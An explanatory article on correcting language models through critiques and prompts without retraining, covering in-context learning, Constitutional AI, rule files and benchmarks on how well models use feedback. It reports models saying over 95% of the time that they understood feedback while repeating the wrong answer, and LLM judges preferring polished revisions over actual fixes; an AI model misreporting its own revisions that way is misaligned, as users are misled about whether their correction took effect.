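# Steering a Language Model by Criticising Its Outputs, Without Retraining

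## How a criticism can change what a model writes

Steering a language model by criticism means telling it, in ordinary words, what is wrong with something it has written, so that it writes something better next. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and produces a continuation. *ConstitutionMaker* (Petridis, Donsbach and colleagues, 2023) gives an example. A person trying out a travel chatbot, VacationBot, mentioned a plan to spend a week in Japan, and the bot answered at once with a full seven-day itinerary. The person objected that the answer took no account of the traveller's interests. A critique like this can change what the bot writes next without changing the program itself, and how it does so explains most of the method's strengths and weaknesses.

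### Weights and context

A language model's output depends on its weights and its context. The weights are numbers set by training, and a large model has many billions of them. The context is all the text the model has when it starts a reply. The model uses both to compute a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Software picks one at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again, building the reply one token at a time.

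Ordinary use of a model does not change its weights. Fine-tuning, which Anthropic's *Glossary* defines as further training of a pretrained model, does change them, but few users can do it. OpenAI is closing the service that lets customers fine-tune its models. According to its *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never used the service could no longer start from 7 May 2026, and active customers will be unable to create new training jobs from 6 January 2027. People with the hardware and data can still train a model whose weights are free to download, but someone using a chat window can change only the context.

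In a chat product, the context usually opens with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from a developer, a company or a user setting. The conversation comes next, sometimes with documents or notes that the software has looked up. The same context may therefore contain instructions from several people. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command covering instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. If VacationBot's developer has told it to open every reply with an itinerary, the model has to weigh the traveller's complaint against that instruction.

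The model does not remember the conversation between turns. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers who build on Claude, describes the interface as stateless, meaning that the programmer's software sends the whole conversation with every request. When the traveller types the objection, the software sends the system prompt, the remark about Japan, the itinerary and the objection, and the model processes all of it as one text. A developer can also write the model's earlier replies in that text by hand. A newer option, still in beta, stores the conversation on Anthropic's servers so that the developer sends only the latest message, but a stored conversation expires five minutes after its last request. With either method, the next reply depends on the earlier text.

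### Why a critique works, and when it stops

A critique works because it becomes part of the text on which the next reply is conditioned. Before the critique, VacationBot's context contained a description of a holiday planner and a mention of a week in Japan, so an itinerary was a likely continuation. The critique adds a complaint that the itinerary ignored the traveller's interests, which makes a question about those interests much more likely. Training also helps, because developers train chat models to follow instructions, and a complaint is easy to take as an instruction.

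Researchers call this kind of adaptation in-context learning. Its mechanisms are still largely unknown, as Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, acknowledge, but they were able to describe its effect exactly. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which draws information from the context into the representation of the current token, and then a feed-forward network, which begins by multiplying that representation by a matrix of weights W. Suppose that for some token the attention layer puts out the vector *a* when the critique is missing from the context and *a* + δ when it is present. The network then computes W(*a* + δ) where it would otherwise have computed W*a*. Dherin and colleagues asked what change to W would have the same effect with the critique deleted, and the smallest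 such change is

ΔW = (Wδ)*a*ᵀ / ‖*a*‖²

Because (W + ΔW)*a* = W*a* + Wδ = W(*a* + δ), a model with slightly edited weights gives the same output without the critique as the original model gives with the critique in its context. The edit is a rank-one matrix, the simplest kind, and it doesn't change how W acts on vectors at right angles to *a*. A longer version of the proof covers a stack of many blocks. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) extends the result to more recent designs. In its experiments on Google's Gemma 3, the patched model without the context produced the same tokens as the original model with it.

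A critique does not retrain the model. The patch is mathematically equivalent to the critique's effect, but the computer never applies it. The formula is useful mainly for showing the limits of a critique. The patch depends on *a*, which differs from token to token, so a critique cannot leave behind a single lasting edit. If the attention layer's output for a token is the same with and without the critique, then δ and the patch are both zero, and the critique has no effect at that point. The equivalence also holds for any text, so it does not guarantee that a critique will produce the change the user wanted.

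A criticism stops affecting the model once its text is gone from the model's input, as happens when the user opens a new conversation. Long conversations can lose the text too. The software that Petridis and colleagues built deletes the oldest turns when the conversation no longer fits into the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can take in. Other systems condense the conversation. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, part of the manual for the coding agent Claude Code, warns that an instruction given only in conversation can disappear when this happens.

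### From critiques to principles

Petridis and colleagues call this way of customising a model "interactive critique". Users criticise the model's outputs in natural language to specify how they should be different. They observe that this often works within a conversation, but that the changes are "not persistent", so users have to repeat themselves in each new conversation. To make the changes last, they turned the critique into a principle, a general rule of behaviour in ordinary language, and put it into the prompt. The critique of VacationBot became a rule that, when a user mentions a location, the bot should ask what interests them before providing an itinerary.

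The idea of principles came from a training method. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to make a chatbot less harmful without collecting human judgements of harm. They wrote roughly ten principles, which they called a constitution. They then gave a model prompts designed to draw out bad behaviour. In one example, the prompt asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommended an app. The researchers then added to the context a prewritten request to identify ways in which that answer was harmful, and the model criticised its own answer. When they asked it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, it advised against the hacking. They could repeat the cycle, drawing a principle at random each time.

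Up to this point, Bai and colleagues had done roughly what a dissatisfied user does, except that the model supplied the criticism. They then did something a user cannot do, which was to fine-tune a model on many of the original questions paired with the revised answers, leaving out the critiques. This taught the model to give the better answer without being criticised first. In a later stage, a model compared pairs of answers according to the principles, and the researchers used its choices, together with human judgements of helpfulness, to train a second model to score answers. They then used those scores in reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

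Developers can also turn complaints into rules, as with VacationBot, though more slowly. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2023) reports that models trained by the method sometimes became judgmental or annoying, and that the company added principles to encourage a more proportionate tone. Anthropic used its principles to produce training data that changed the model's weights, whereas Petridis and colleagues put theirs in the prompt, where they work only as long as they remain there. The researchers noted that principles gathered from users could later serve as a source of training data.

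### Where a correction can be kept

A prompt is one of several places to keep a correction while the weights stay fixed.

| Method | Where the correction is kept | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-up message | In the conversation | Until the conversation ends, or the software trims or condenses it |
| Principle in the prompt | In standing text sent with every reply | As long as that prompt stays in use |
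| Memory store or rule file | In a file or database outside the model | Across sessions, whenever the software loads it into the context |
| Automatically rewritten prompt | In a new version of the prompt, which a program drafts from feedback | Until someone replaces that version |
| External check | In code that inspects what the model produces | As long as the code runs, whatever the context holds |

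A memory store holds notes from past sessions, and a rule file is a text file of standing instructions that a coding agent loads when it starts. *The AI Hippocampus* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the subject, calls such stores explicit memory, in contrast to the implicit memory held in the weights. Claude Code has a rule file, which the user writes, and notes that the model writes for itself, partly from the user's corrections. Anthropic's manual describes both as "context, not enforced configuration", so the model may not follow them.

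The external check is the only entry in the table that doesn't rely on the model's response to a piece of text. For instructions that must take effect every time, Anthropic recommends a hook, a command that runs at a fixed point in the agent's work regardless of what the model decides. A travel company could similarly have its software hold back any itinerary until the traveller has answered a question about their interests. Such checks only work for faults that a program can recognise, which probably excludes an itinerary feeling generic.

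Activation steering also leaves the weights unchanged, but it doesn't work through conversation. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, that represent the text so far. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which an engineer adds a fixed vector to the activations at some layer and the later layers process the result. To find the vector, the engineer commonly takes two contrasting groups of examples, averages the activations for each group, and subtracts one average from the other. For VacationBot, one group might be replies that open with a question and the other replies that open with an itinerary. The engineer needs access to the model's internals and must choose the examples and how strongly to apply the vector, so a traveller can't steer VacationBot this way by criticising its replies.

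Activation steering has generally not worked better than prompting. Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Steering Vector* that plain prompting has often beaten it on AxBench, a large comparison of steering methods. Their own method, which replaces the single fixed vector with learned changes that vary from token to token, is the first learned method to beat prompting there consistently. This fits with a suggestion in *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) that prompting is itself a kind of activation steering that makes a different adjustment at every token.

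### Four tests of a correction

A correction can succeed in one respect and fail in another, so asking only whether it worked is too vague.

**Uptake** is whether the next output fixes the fault described in the critique. VacationBot shows uptake if its next message asks about the traveller's interests, or at least builds the itinerary around interests already mentioned. However, a model may also fix the fault when it is only asked to improve its answer. To account for this, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, compare revisions made with the user's feedback against revisions made without it. If VacationBot asks about interests just as often after a bare "try again", the content of the complaint did not cause the improvement.

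**Reliability** is how often the model follows a correction in the cases where it applies. One good reply about Japan is weak evidence of reliability, because the software draws tokens at random and can produce different replies from the same context. A fairer test would put the rule in the prompt, run a hundred conversations about different trips, and count how many times the question comes before the itinerary. The model may not follow a rule even when it is in the context. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on preferences that users had expressed earlier. The agents complied with 31.6% of them when given no rules and with only 55.0% when the full set of rules was in the context. Zhou and colleagues call the difference between having a correction available and acting on it the access–compliance gap.

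**Persistence** is whether the correction still holds later in the conversation, in new sessions and after a model update. If the traveller adds a week in Korea twenty turns later, VacationBot should still ask what they would like to do there instead of writing another seven-day plan. A follow-up message may have dropped out of the context by then, and it will be missing from a new conversation unless some software has saved it. A principle in the prompt is still there in both cases. A change of model is harder to plan for, because the new model has different weights and may respond to the same rule differently. Such changes come regularly. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, but may give as little as two weeks for a preview.

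**Scope** is the set of situations in which a correction is meant to apply. The traveller complained about one itinerary, but the rule covers every location that anyone mentions, so it may be too broad. A user who opens with "a week in Japan, mostly temples and noodles" has already stated their interests and will find the question tiresome. Another may want a rough plan immediately, with no questions. In both cases VacationBot could follow the rule exactly and still do the wrong thing. Scope also has to be settled before anyone can measure reliability, because a reply that skips the question is a failure only if the rule applies to that user.

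## Getting one answer corrected

The most direct way to correct an answer is to reply to it, and people do this often. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that about 10% of 159,134 queries in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, were requests for some kind of revision. Whether the revision fixes the fault, which is the test of uptake, depends a good deal on how much information the complaint contains.

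### What people say about a bad answer

Don-Yehiya and colleagues sort the feedback in real conversations into five types. The user may repeat or rephrase the request, point out an error and correct it, point out an error without correcting it, ask whether the answer is right, or say that it was good. Their main experiment used complaints at three levels of detail: "this is wrong", a statement of the problem, and an instruction for fixing it.

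In one example, a user wants to clear old accounts out of a database, and the model replies with the command `DELETE FROM users`. The command has no condition, so it would delete every account.

If the user writes only "Wrong", the model has to find the fault. It may well add the missing condition, because the request was about old accounts, but it could also leave the command unchanged and add a warning about backups. "That would delete everyone" points to the missing condition, but the model still has to guess how the database marks old accounts, say by a status column or the date of the last login. "Add WHERE status = 'inactive'" gives the exact condition, so the model only has to put it in the right place.

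Many complaints concern the user's own needs rather than an error. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. They used Gemini 3 Flash to classify whether acting on each real complaint would improve the answer for anyone else who asked the same question, and the result was yes for 47.9%. A human annotator checked 165 of these classifications and agreed with 86.1%. So about half of the complaints were personal, and a model cannot discover personal requirements by rereading its own answer.

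### How much the detail helps

To measure what a complaint contributes, Don-Yehiya and colleagues needed answers with known faults. They took 500 hard questions from real users, on subjects such as programming, mathematics and logic, together with answers by OpenAI's o3 model. Gemini 3 Flash then made four damaged versions of each answer, 2,000 in all. One version swapped a cause with its effect, one deleted an essential detail, one replaced a name or number with a plausible wrong one, and one reversed a piece of logic. The same model wrote the complaints, in the short, slightly lazy style of someone typing on a phone.

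Gemini 3 Flash and a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, revised each damaged answer once with the complaint and once with only an instruction to improve the response. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, received the correct fix and judged whether each revision had made it.

| What the model received | Faults fixed by Gemini 3 Flash | Faults fixed by Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No complaint | 86.3% | 49.2% |
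| "This is wrong" | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| A statement of the problem | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| An instruction for fixing it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

The two middle rows come from a smaller sample of 400 answers. The paper is inconsistent about Qwen3-8B, since its running text gives the first and last figures as 42.7% and 77.9%, but the gain is large either way. The smaller model gained far more percentage points from the full correction, but it also had far more left to fix. The correction fixed a similar share of the faults each model would otherwise have missed, a little under 70% for Gemini and a little over 60% for Qwen.

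Telling a model only that its answer is wrong is better than no feedback on average, though perhaps not always. In one breakdown of the results for Gemini 3 Flash, it lowered the rate from 84.8% to 79.6% on answers with a cause and effect swapped. That difference could easily be chance, or the model may have changed the wrong part of some answers because it was told only that something was wrong.

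The researchers also ran the comparison on 1,000 complaints from real conversations, keeping only those that would apply to every user. Gemini 3 Flash fixed the fault in 70% of cases without the complaint and 89% with it, while Qwen3-8B went from 26% to 53%. Real faults were evidently harder to find than planted ones. Here the larger model made better use of the complaint, which removed nearly two thirds of its failures but only a little over a third of the smaller model's.

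These real-world rates are rough, because the judge agreed only weakly with human annotators who scored a sample of the same revisions. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.24 on the real answers, compared with 0.81 on the damaged ones. A real complaint may not contain enough information for anyone to tell whether a revision is right. The rates also probably understate how useful feedback is in daily life, because they leave out personal complaints, which a model is least likely to anticipate.

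### Asking for another try

Gemini 3 Flash fixed most of the planted faults even when the user made no complaint, so users may not need to explain what is wrong. Madaan and colleagues reported in *Self-Refine* (2023) that models could improve their answers by criticising and rewriting them. But Huang and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that this mostly failed on reasoning problems without good outside feedback. Both papers tested models that are now long out of date.

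Lee and colleagues studied the same question with 34 models, the newest from the summer of 2025, and 1,000 problems in 11 fields, including law and the humanities as well as mathematics. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no items, and an answer passes only if it meets all of them. In one condition, the model could revise its answer over five turns with no feedback. In the other, the model received a list of the checklist items it had failed at each turn.

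| Model | First answer | Fifth turn, no feedback | Fifth turn, told which items it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8.4% | 10.7% | 93.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4% | 1.0% | 30.1% |

Revising without feedback barely improved the answers, and some models got slightly worse. Most models also stopped revising after three or four turns, while the answer was still failing. The main exception was law, where Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points without feedback.

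A model could fail here because it can't find the fault or because it can't fix it. To separate the two, Lee and colleagues gave two models the whole checklist without saying which items they had failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 75.8% by the fifth turn, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 48.2%, compared with 4.6% when it had no checklist. So a large part of the difficulty was knowing what to look for. When the researchers disclosed only half of the items in another test, the models fixed the faults they were told about and did poorly on the rest. But the guided scores are somewhat inflated, because the checklist for most problems was derived from a reference answer, so a failed item may reveal part of the solution.

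In *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026), Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues report results that seem at first to contradict this. They tested thirteen open-weight models, including the recent Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families, on problems with checkable answers, and gave each model up to ten attempts. In one condition the model simply tried again, in another it received feedback written by the same model, and in a third it received feedback from a different model. The table gives the share of problems solved by the tenth attempt.

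| Task | Trying again | Feedback from the same model | Best outside feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics) | 43.9% | 48.6% | 60.5% |
| Codeforces (competitive programming) | 52.8% | 57.0% | 68.7% |
| Linguini (language puzzles) | 12.0% | 12.6% | 21.6% |
| ARC-AGI-1 (visual pattern puzzles) | 18.2% | 26.9% | 33.2% |

On the mathematics problems, trying again raised the score by 20.7 points, while Lee and colleagues found gains of about two points. The difference probably comes from the set-up. Cupiał and colleagues had software check each answer and end the attempt as soon as one was correct, so a model was asked to continue only when it was wrong and could never spoil a right answer. The models that Lee and colleagues tested had to decide for themselves whether to change anything. Someone in a chat window who says "try again" only when the answer is bad is closer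 to Cupiał and colleagues' set-up, provided they can tell when an answer is bad.

On the mathematics problems, simple retrying accounted for more than half of the gain seen with the best outside feedback. The true share may be larger, because the best feedback model for each recipient was picked after the results were in.

### Answers that stay wrong

Good feedback sometimes fails too. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FEEDBACK FRICTION*, tested how far correction can go when the feedback is close to ideal. A solver model answers a question. If the answer is wrong, the solver receives feedback and tries again, with all its earlier attempts and the feedback on them in its context. This repeats until the answer is right, for up to ten rounds.

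The researchers compared three types of feedback. In the simplest, the solver learned only that its answer was wrong. In the second, the solver wrote comments on its own attempt, using the correct answer and a worked solution if there was one. In the third, a separate model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote the comments from the same material. Software masked the correct answer wherever the comments revealed it. The solvers were Llama 3.3, two versions of Llama 4, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking. The newest date from early 2025.

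More detailed feedback again led to higher scores. With comments from GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME 2024 (competition mathematics problems) and 96.5% on GPQA (difficult science questions). These scores were 26.7 and 10.6 points higher, respectively, than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds, and then the scores levelled off.

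Jiang and colleagues compared these plateaus with a target accuracy, meaning the score of an ideal solver that made full use of the feedback it was given. They define the target in words and print no formula. They do connect it to their classification of the remaining failures, and they note that poor feedback lowers it, which suggests a calculation like this:

target = *A* + *r*(1 − *A*)

Here *A* is the accuracy after the last round, and *r* is the share of the remaining failures in which the solver did not act on sound feedback. A solver that finished at 80% with *r* = 0.7 would have a target of 94%.

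On AIME even the best solvers finished 15 to 25 points below their targets, and on GPQA 3 to 8 points below. The Claude models became nearly perfect at multiplying five-digit numbers. No solver got above 20% on base-16 multiplication, although the feedback was also weaker there. Every solver also fell short on the tests of general knowledge.

To find out why, the researchers had OpenAI's o4-mini sort the failures that remained for the two Claude models. Its labels matched human annotators' labels in 96% of a checked sample. For Claude 3.7 with extended thinking, the solver had failed to use sound feedback in 62.8% of the remaining failures on MMLU Pro (multiple-choice questions from many subjects), 71.7% on TriviaQA (trivia), 85.7% on GPQA and all of them on AIME. Wrong or unclear feedback caused most of the others. The AIME figure covers very few cases, since AIME has only 30 problems.

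One of these failures was on a problem about the probability that a random point in a rectangle is closer to the centre than to any corner. Llama 4 Scout answered 1/4 instead of 1/2, because it treated the region near the centre as a smaller rectangle. The feedback explained that the region's boundaries are generally slanted lines. When the researchers asked whether it had updated its understanding, the model answered yes and repeated the point about slanted lines, but then gave 1/4 again. Across all the tasks, solvers said more than 95% of the time that they understood the feedback, so a model's claim to have understood a criticism is very weak evidence that it will correct its answer.

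Another example counts against the feedback more than the solver. A multiple-choice question asked which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution, and Llama 4 Scout chose wheat. The feedback hinted that a different cereal had come first but could not name it, and the model chose wheat again. Jiang and colleagues present this as resistance to feedback. Yet the solver was missing one fact, and the experiment was designed to withhold exactly that fact. (Wheat is a defensible answer too, and what happens when users challenge answers that were right is a separate problem, taken up later.)

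### Confidence and other explanations

The best predictor of resistance that Jiang and colleagues found was the solver's confidence in its answer. They measured it with semantic entropy. The solver answers the same prompt 50 times, the researchers group the outputs that give the same final answer, and they estimate a probability *p*ᵢ for each group. The entropy is then

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

If all 50 outputs agree, the entropy *H* is zero. If they split evenly between two answers, it is log 2, or about 0.69. When entropy was low, the solver corrected almost none of its wrong answers after feedback, and when it was high, the solver corrected between 40% and 80% of them. A user can roughly check this by regenerating the answer a few times. If the same mistake comes back every time, telling the model "that's wrong" is unlikely to correct it.

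The results did not support several other explanations. Longer calculations were not consistently harder to correct, since Llama 4 Scout improved more on six-digit than five-digit multiplication. Improvement was also not consistently related to familiarity with the subject, which the researchers estimated from Wikipedia page views. The three Llama models mostly failed on different questions, so a shared set of impossible questions did not explain the failures. Rearranging the same material as a conversation made little difference.

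The researchers also tried to make the solver's answers more varied. Raising the randomness of its output from round to round did little by itself. Having the solver produce 25 answers and throwing out any it had already given worked better, but scores stayed below the target.

### What newer models do

The plateaus may not apply to current models, and some evidence suggests they have become less of a problem. Gemini 3 Flash, which is much newer than the solvers Jiang and colleagues tested, fixed 95.6% of planted faults in a single revision when the complaint contained the fix. That is an easier test, though, because the answer wasn't masked.

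Cupiał and colleagues came closer to repeating the experiment. They tested thirteen models, including some from 2026, and found a similar curve. The first attempt after feedback produced between 30.5% and 58.1% of the total gain over ten attempts, depending on the task, and by the fifth attempt the models had achieved between 70.8% and 86.8% of it. They did not calculate a target accuracy, so it's unclear how much of the flattening came from resistance and how much from problems that were too hard. They also did not test the strongest commercial models.

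They had every model both give and receive feedback, so they could compare how much each role mattered. The identity of the model receiving feedback explained at least 77% of the variation in gains, and the identity of the model giving it explained at most about 12%. Skill at using feedback was also partly separate from skill at the task. GPT-OSS-120B started ahead of Gemma 4 31B on three of the four tasks, but Gemma usually gained much more and finished ahead. If someone's corrections keep failing, changing the model may therefore help more than rewording the complaint.

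Developers can train models to use feedback better, though this changes the weights. Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, point to earlier evidence that the usual training of chat models may weaken their ability to use feedback. Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics conversations in which a teacher model commented on its attempts. When they tested it on other subjects, again with a teacher, its score rose from 42% to 56% on Linguini, from 33.3% to 37.0% on Codeforces and from 20.5% to 23.6% on ARC-AGI. Training on mathematics without the conversations made almost no difference, so the model seems to have improved at using comments and not only at mathematics. *MulFeRL* (2026) describes another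 training method built on several rounds of verbal feedback, and Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, propose training directly on the messages that users send after an answer.

### What to put in the critique

The results look inconsistent mainly because the amount of information in the feedback varied so much. Claude 3.7 Sonnet levelled off below its target when the comments could not disclose the answer, but it reached 93.3% in RefineBench, where the feedback listed the specific requirements it had missed. The tasks differed, so the comparison is loose, but an experiment by Cupiał and colleagues also supports this explanation. They gave the model writing the feedback access to the correct answer, with instructions not to reveal it. On the language puzzles, which the feedback model had struggled to solve itself, this raised the share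 of problems solved from 19.5% to 46.3%. On the programming problems it made almost no difference, since the feedback model already had the results of running the code.

A critique therefore helps most when it supplies something the model lacks and can't easily work out. If the model could have found the fault by rereading its answer, explaining the fault helps little more than saying "try again". With VacationBot, "this is too generic" doesn't indicate what would be better, while "I like temples and noodles, and I land in Osaka, not Tokyo" adds facts that weren't in the model's context. The rectangle problem shows that information isn't always enough. In such cases, the user may have to explain the next step of the reasoning as well as the mistake.

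The half-checklist result is a reason to list every fault at once. A user who mentions two of four problems should expect those two to be fixed, and will probably have to ask again for the others. It also makes sense to say which parts of the answer should stay as they are, because revision can break parts that were right. When DeepSeek-R1 revised without feedback in the RefineBench tests, 19.1% of the graded results went from right to wrong between the second and third turns, and only 8.1% went from wrong to right.

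After two or three failed corrections, more complaints of the same kind are unlikely to help much, and earlier corrections can lose their effect as the conversation gets longer. The user can instead give the model the right answer, edit the output by hand or take the question to another model.

### Checking the revision

A revision can look better without fixing what the user complained about, and language models are poor at detecting this. Don-Yehiya and colleagues followed the standard practice of using an LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares models' outputs. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the conversation and two revisions, one made with the user's complaint and one without, and asked which was better. They did not give it the complaint. On the real conversations, it preferred the revision made without the complaint in 55.4% of the larger model's pairs and the one made with it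 in only 32.5%.

That might be reasonable if both revisions had fixed the fault, so the researchers looked just at pairs in which only the revision made with feedback had fixed it.

| Which model made the revisions | Judge chose the fixed answer, planted faults | Judge chose the fixed answer, real complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54.6% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | about 81% | 54.0% |

The figures for planted faults are more trustworthy, because with real complaints it was often unclear which revision had fixed the problem. Even so, the judge failed to pick the corrected answer in almost half of Gemini's pairs.

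This seems to be partly because a judge overlooks the faults that a similar model would overlook when revising. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen's revisions, it chose the fixed answer 87.7% of the time if it had been able to repair the same fault unaided, and 72.2% if it had needed the complaint. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger judge, had less trouble, choosing the fixed answer in 95.2% of such pairs in a smaller test with revisions by GPT-OSS-20B.

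Style also misleads the judge. Revisions made with a complaint had more substantive changes, while those made without one had more changes to tone, length and formatting. The researchers tried combining the two by having Gemini 3 Flash polish an answer first and then correct it using the complaint. The judge still preferred an answer polished twice, by 57.3% to 28.9%.

This bias may have led earlier researchers to underrate user feedback. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) used an automatic scoring model and found that answers regenerated from scratch scored higher than answers revised with the user's comments. They concluded that such comments were a noisy signal, but Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that the scoring was at fault.

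Human annotators also struggled to compare long answers on unfamiliar subjects, and they could not guarantee that a revision had introduced no new errors. Checking for one particular fault is easier. When Gemini 3.1 Pro was given the correct fix and asked only whether a revision had made it, its verdicts on planted faults agreed well with those of human annotators. For the database command, that means checking for the WHERE clause before judging which answer reads better.

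## Keeping a correction in force through a conversation

A correction that fixes the next answer may not last. Suppose the traveller tells VacationBot "I land in Osaka, not Tokyo", and the next plan starts in Osaka. The messages about Tokyo and any plan the bot built around them are still in the context, and only the traveller's one sentence cancels them. The model has to work out which city applies each time it replies, and it can be right in one reply and wrong in the next. This is another case of the access–compliance gap, since the model still has the correction but may not act on it.

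### Requirements spread over several messages

Models have trouble with long conversations even when the user corrects nothing. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took 600 instructions from existing tests and split each into small pieces. The instructions covered six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and arithmetic. One problem asks how long a boy needs to reach 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour while 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the first message asks only how long before he is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add his speed, the target and the melting, one at a time, with a second language model playing the user.

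Across 15 models, scores fell by an average of 39% when the instruction was split across several messages instead of given all at once. Rewording explained little of the drop, since models that received all the pieces in one message, as a bulleted list, kept 95.1% of their original performance.

Laban and colleagues ran every conversation ten times to see whether the models had become less able or less reliable. They measured ability by the 90th-percentile score for each instruction, and unreliability by the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Ability fell by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. So the models could usually still do the task in a good run, but bad runs became much worse. Removing the deliberate randomness from the models' output didn't fix the unreliability, and splitting an instruction into just two messages was enough to cause it.

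The drop occurred partly because the models answered too early. They guessed at details the user had not yet given, then kept relying on those guesses after the user gave the real ones. They also gave more weight to the first and last messages than to those in between, which makes a correction halfway through easier to miss. The drop did not appear in a translation task where each message only added more sentences to translate. It seems to arise when new information changes the whole answer, as a correction often does.

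### Changing a requirement

In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the user also changes their mind. The paper's benchmark, Intent-Eval, adapts 414 of the earlier tasks: 104 on calling software tools, 100 on programming, 107 on database queries and 103 on arithmetic. In one task, a chef buys four 50-pound bags of onions at $1.50 a pound. The user asks for the total cost, then mentions the number of bags, and the conversation continues in one of four ways.

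| Condition | What the user says next | Bags in effect | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing extra | 4 | $300 |
| Neutral | Two questions about how the number of bags matters | 4 | $300 |
| Retained | Suggests 2 bags, then rejects the idea | 4 | $300 |
| Revised | Suggests 2 bags, then accepts the idea | 2 | $150 |

The user then gives the weight and the price, and the researchers score only the final answer. Four bags cost 4 × 50 × $1.50 = $300, and two cost $150. A model that answers $150 after the rejection has probably used the cancelled number, and one that answers $300 after the acceptance has probably kept the original number.

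Chen and colleagues also put the same tasks into single messages, with and without the change of mind. These are the averages for eight models.

| Version of the task | In one message | Spread over turns |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.7% | 55.4% |
| With neutral questions | Not tested | 51.0% |
| Change accepted | 85.1% | 49.9% |
| Change rejected | 84.2% | 47.4% |

Most of the loss comes from spreading the task over several turns, which lowers scores by 36 points before anyone changes anything. Accepting a change lowers them by a further 5.5 points, but the neutral questions alone lower them by 4.4, so the correction itself does little more harm than the extra talk around it. A rejected change lowers scores by 8.1 points, perhaps because the latest number in the conversation is then the wrong one.

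The confusion can occur within a single message. When the message gave the revised number of bags, 2, from the start, the average was 90.9%. When it gave 4 bags and then changed the number to 2, the average was 85.1%.

The wrong answers often contained the cancelled value. Chen and colleagues pooled results from ten models and looked at tasks that a model had got right in the original conversation but wrong after a change of mind. The rejected value appeared in 446 of 748 new errors after a rejection, and the replaced value appeared in 201 of 649 after an acceptance. Some of those answers may have mentioned the cancelled value without using it, since the check also covered explanations and comments. Other answers clearly used it. When a user considered raising a worker's pay from $0.80 to $0.90 per task and decided against it, GPT-5.6 Luna calculated with $0.90 anyway. Claude Sonnet 5 kept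 using 20% after a user approved raising a car payment from 20% to 21% of a paycheck.

Repeated changes of mind make this worse. In a test of four models, four rejected proposals in a row lowered accuracy by 20.8 points, compared with 8.1 points for four rounds of neutral questions. Four rounds of further questions after a decision lowered accuracy by another 2.7 points after a rejection and 3.5 after an acceptance.

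Some models did much better at programming than at other tasks. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 93% when the task was spread over turns, 93% after an accepted change and 85% after a rejected one. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 95%, 86% and 93% in the same conditions. Chen and colleagues suggest that recent work on coding agents may have helped. The change was also easy to follow, because in every programming task it only renamed a function. Both models scored below 50% on database queries and tool calls in every condition that spread the task over turns. Not every model did as well at programming, since neutral questions alone lowered Claude Sonnet 5's score from 88% to 58%.

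In these tests, the user's message that settles the matter also never repeats the value. The user writes "Ignore that revision" instead of "keep it at 4 bags", so the model has to work out which value to keep. Intent-Eval did not test whether stating the value works better.

### Why short conversations are safer

Simple revisions did much less damage in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026). The study tested models including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in conversations where the user revealed a detail, revised one, or moved to a related task. The table shows GPT-5.5's accuracy when each kind of change happened twice.

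| What changed | Arithmetic | Database queries |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (one message) | 99.0% | 80.0% |
| Two details revised | 97.0% | 77.0% |
| Two switches of task | 87.5% | 65.0% |
| Two of each, including two details revealed late | 80.5% | 71.0% |

Revising two details lowered scores by only two or three points. The conversations that contained only revisions had three turns, and the user had already given the rest of the task, whereas Chen and colleagues spread the whole task across turns. A correction is probably fairly safe when the original request was complete and the conversation is short.

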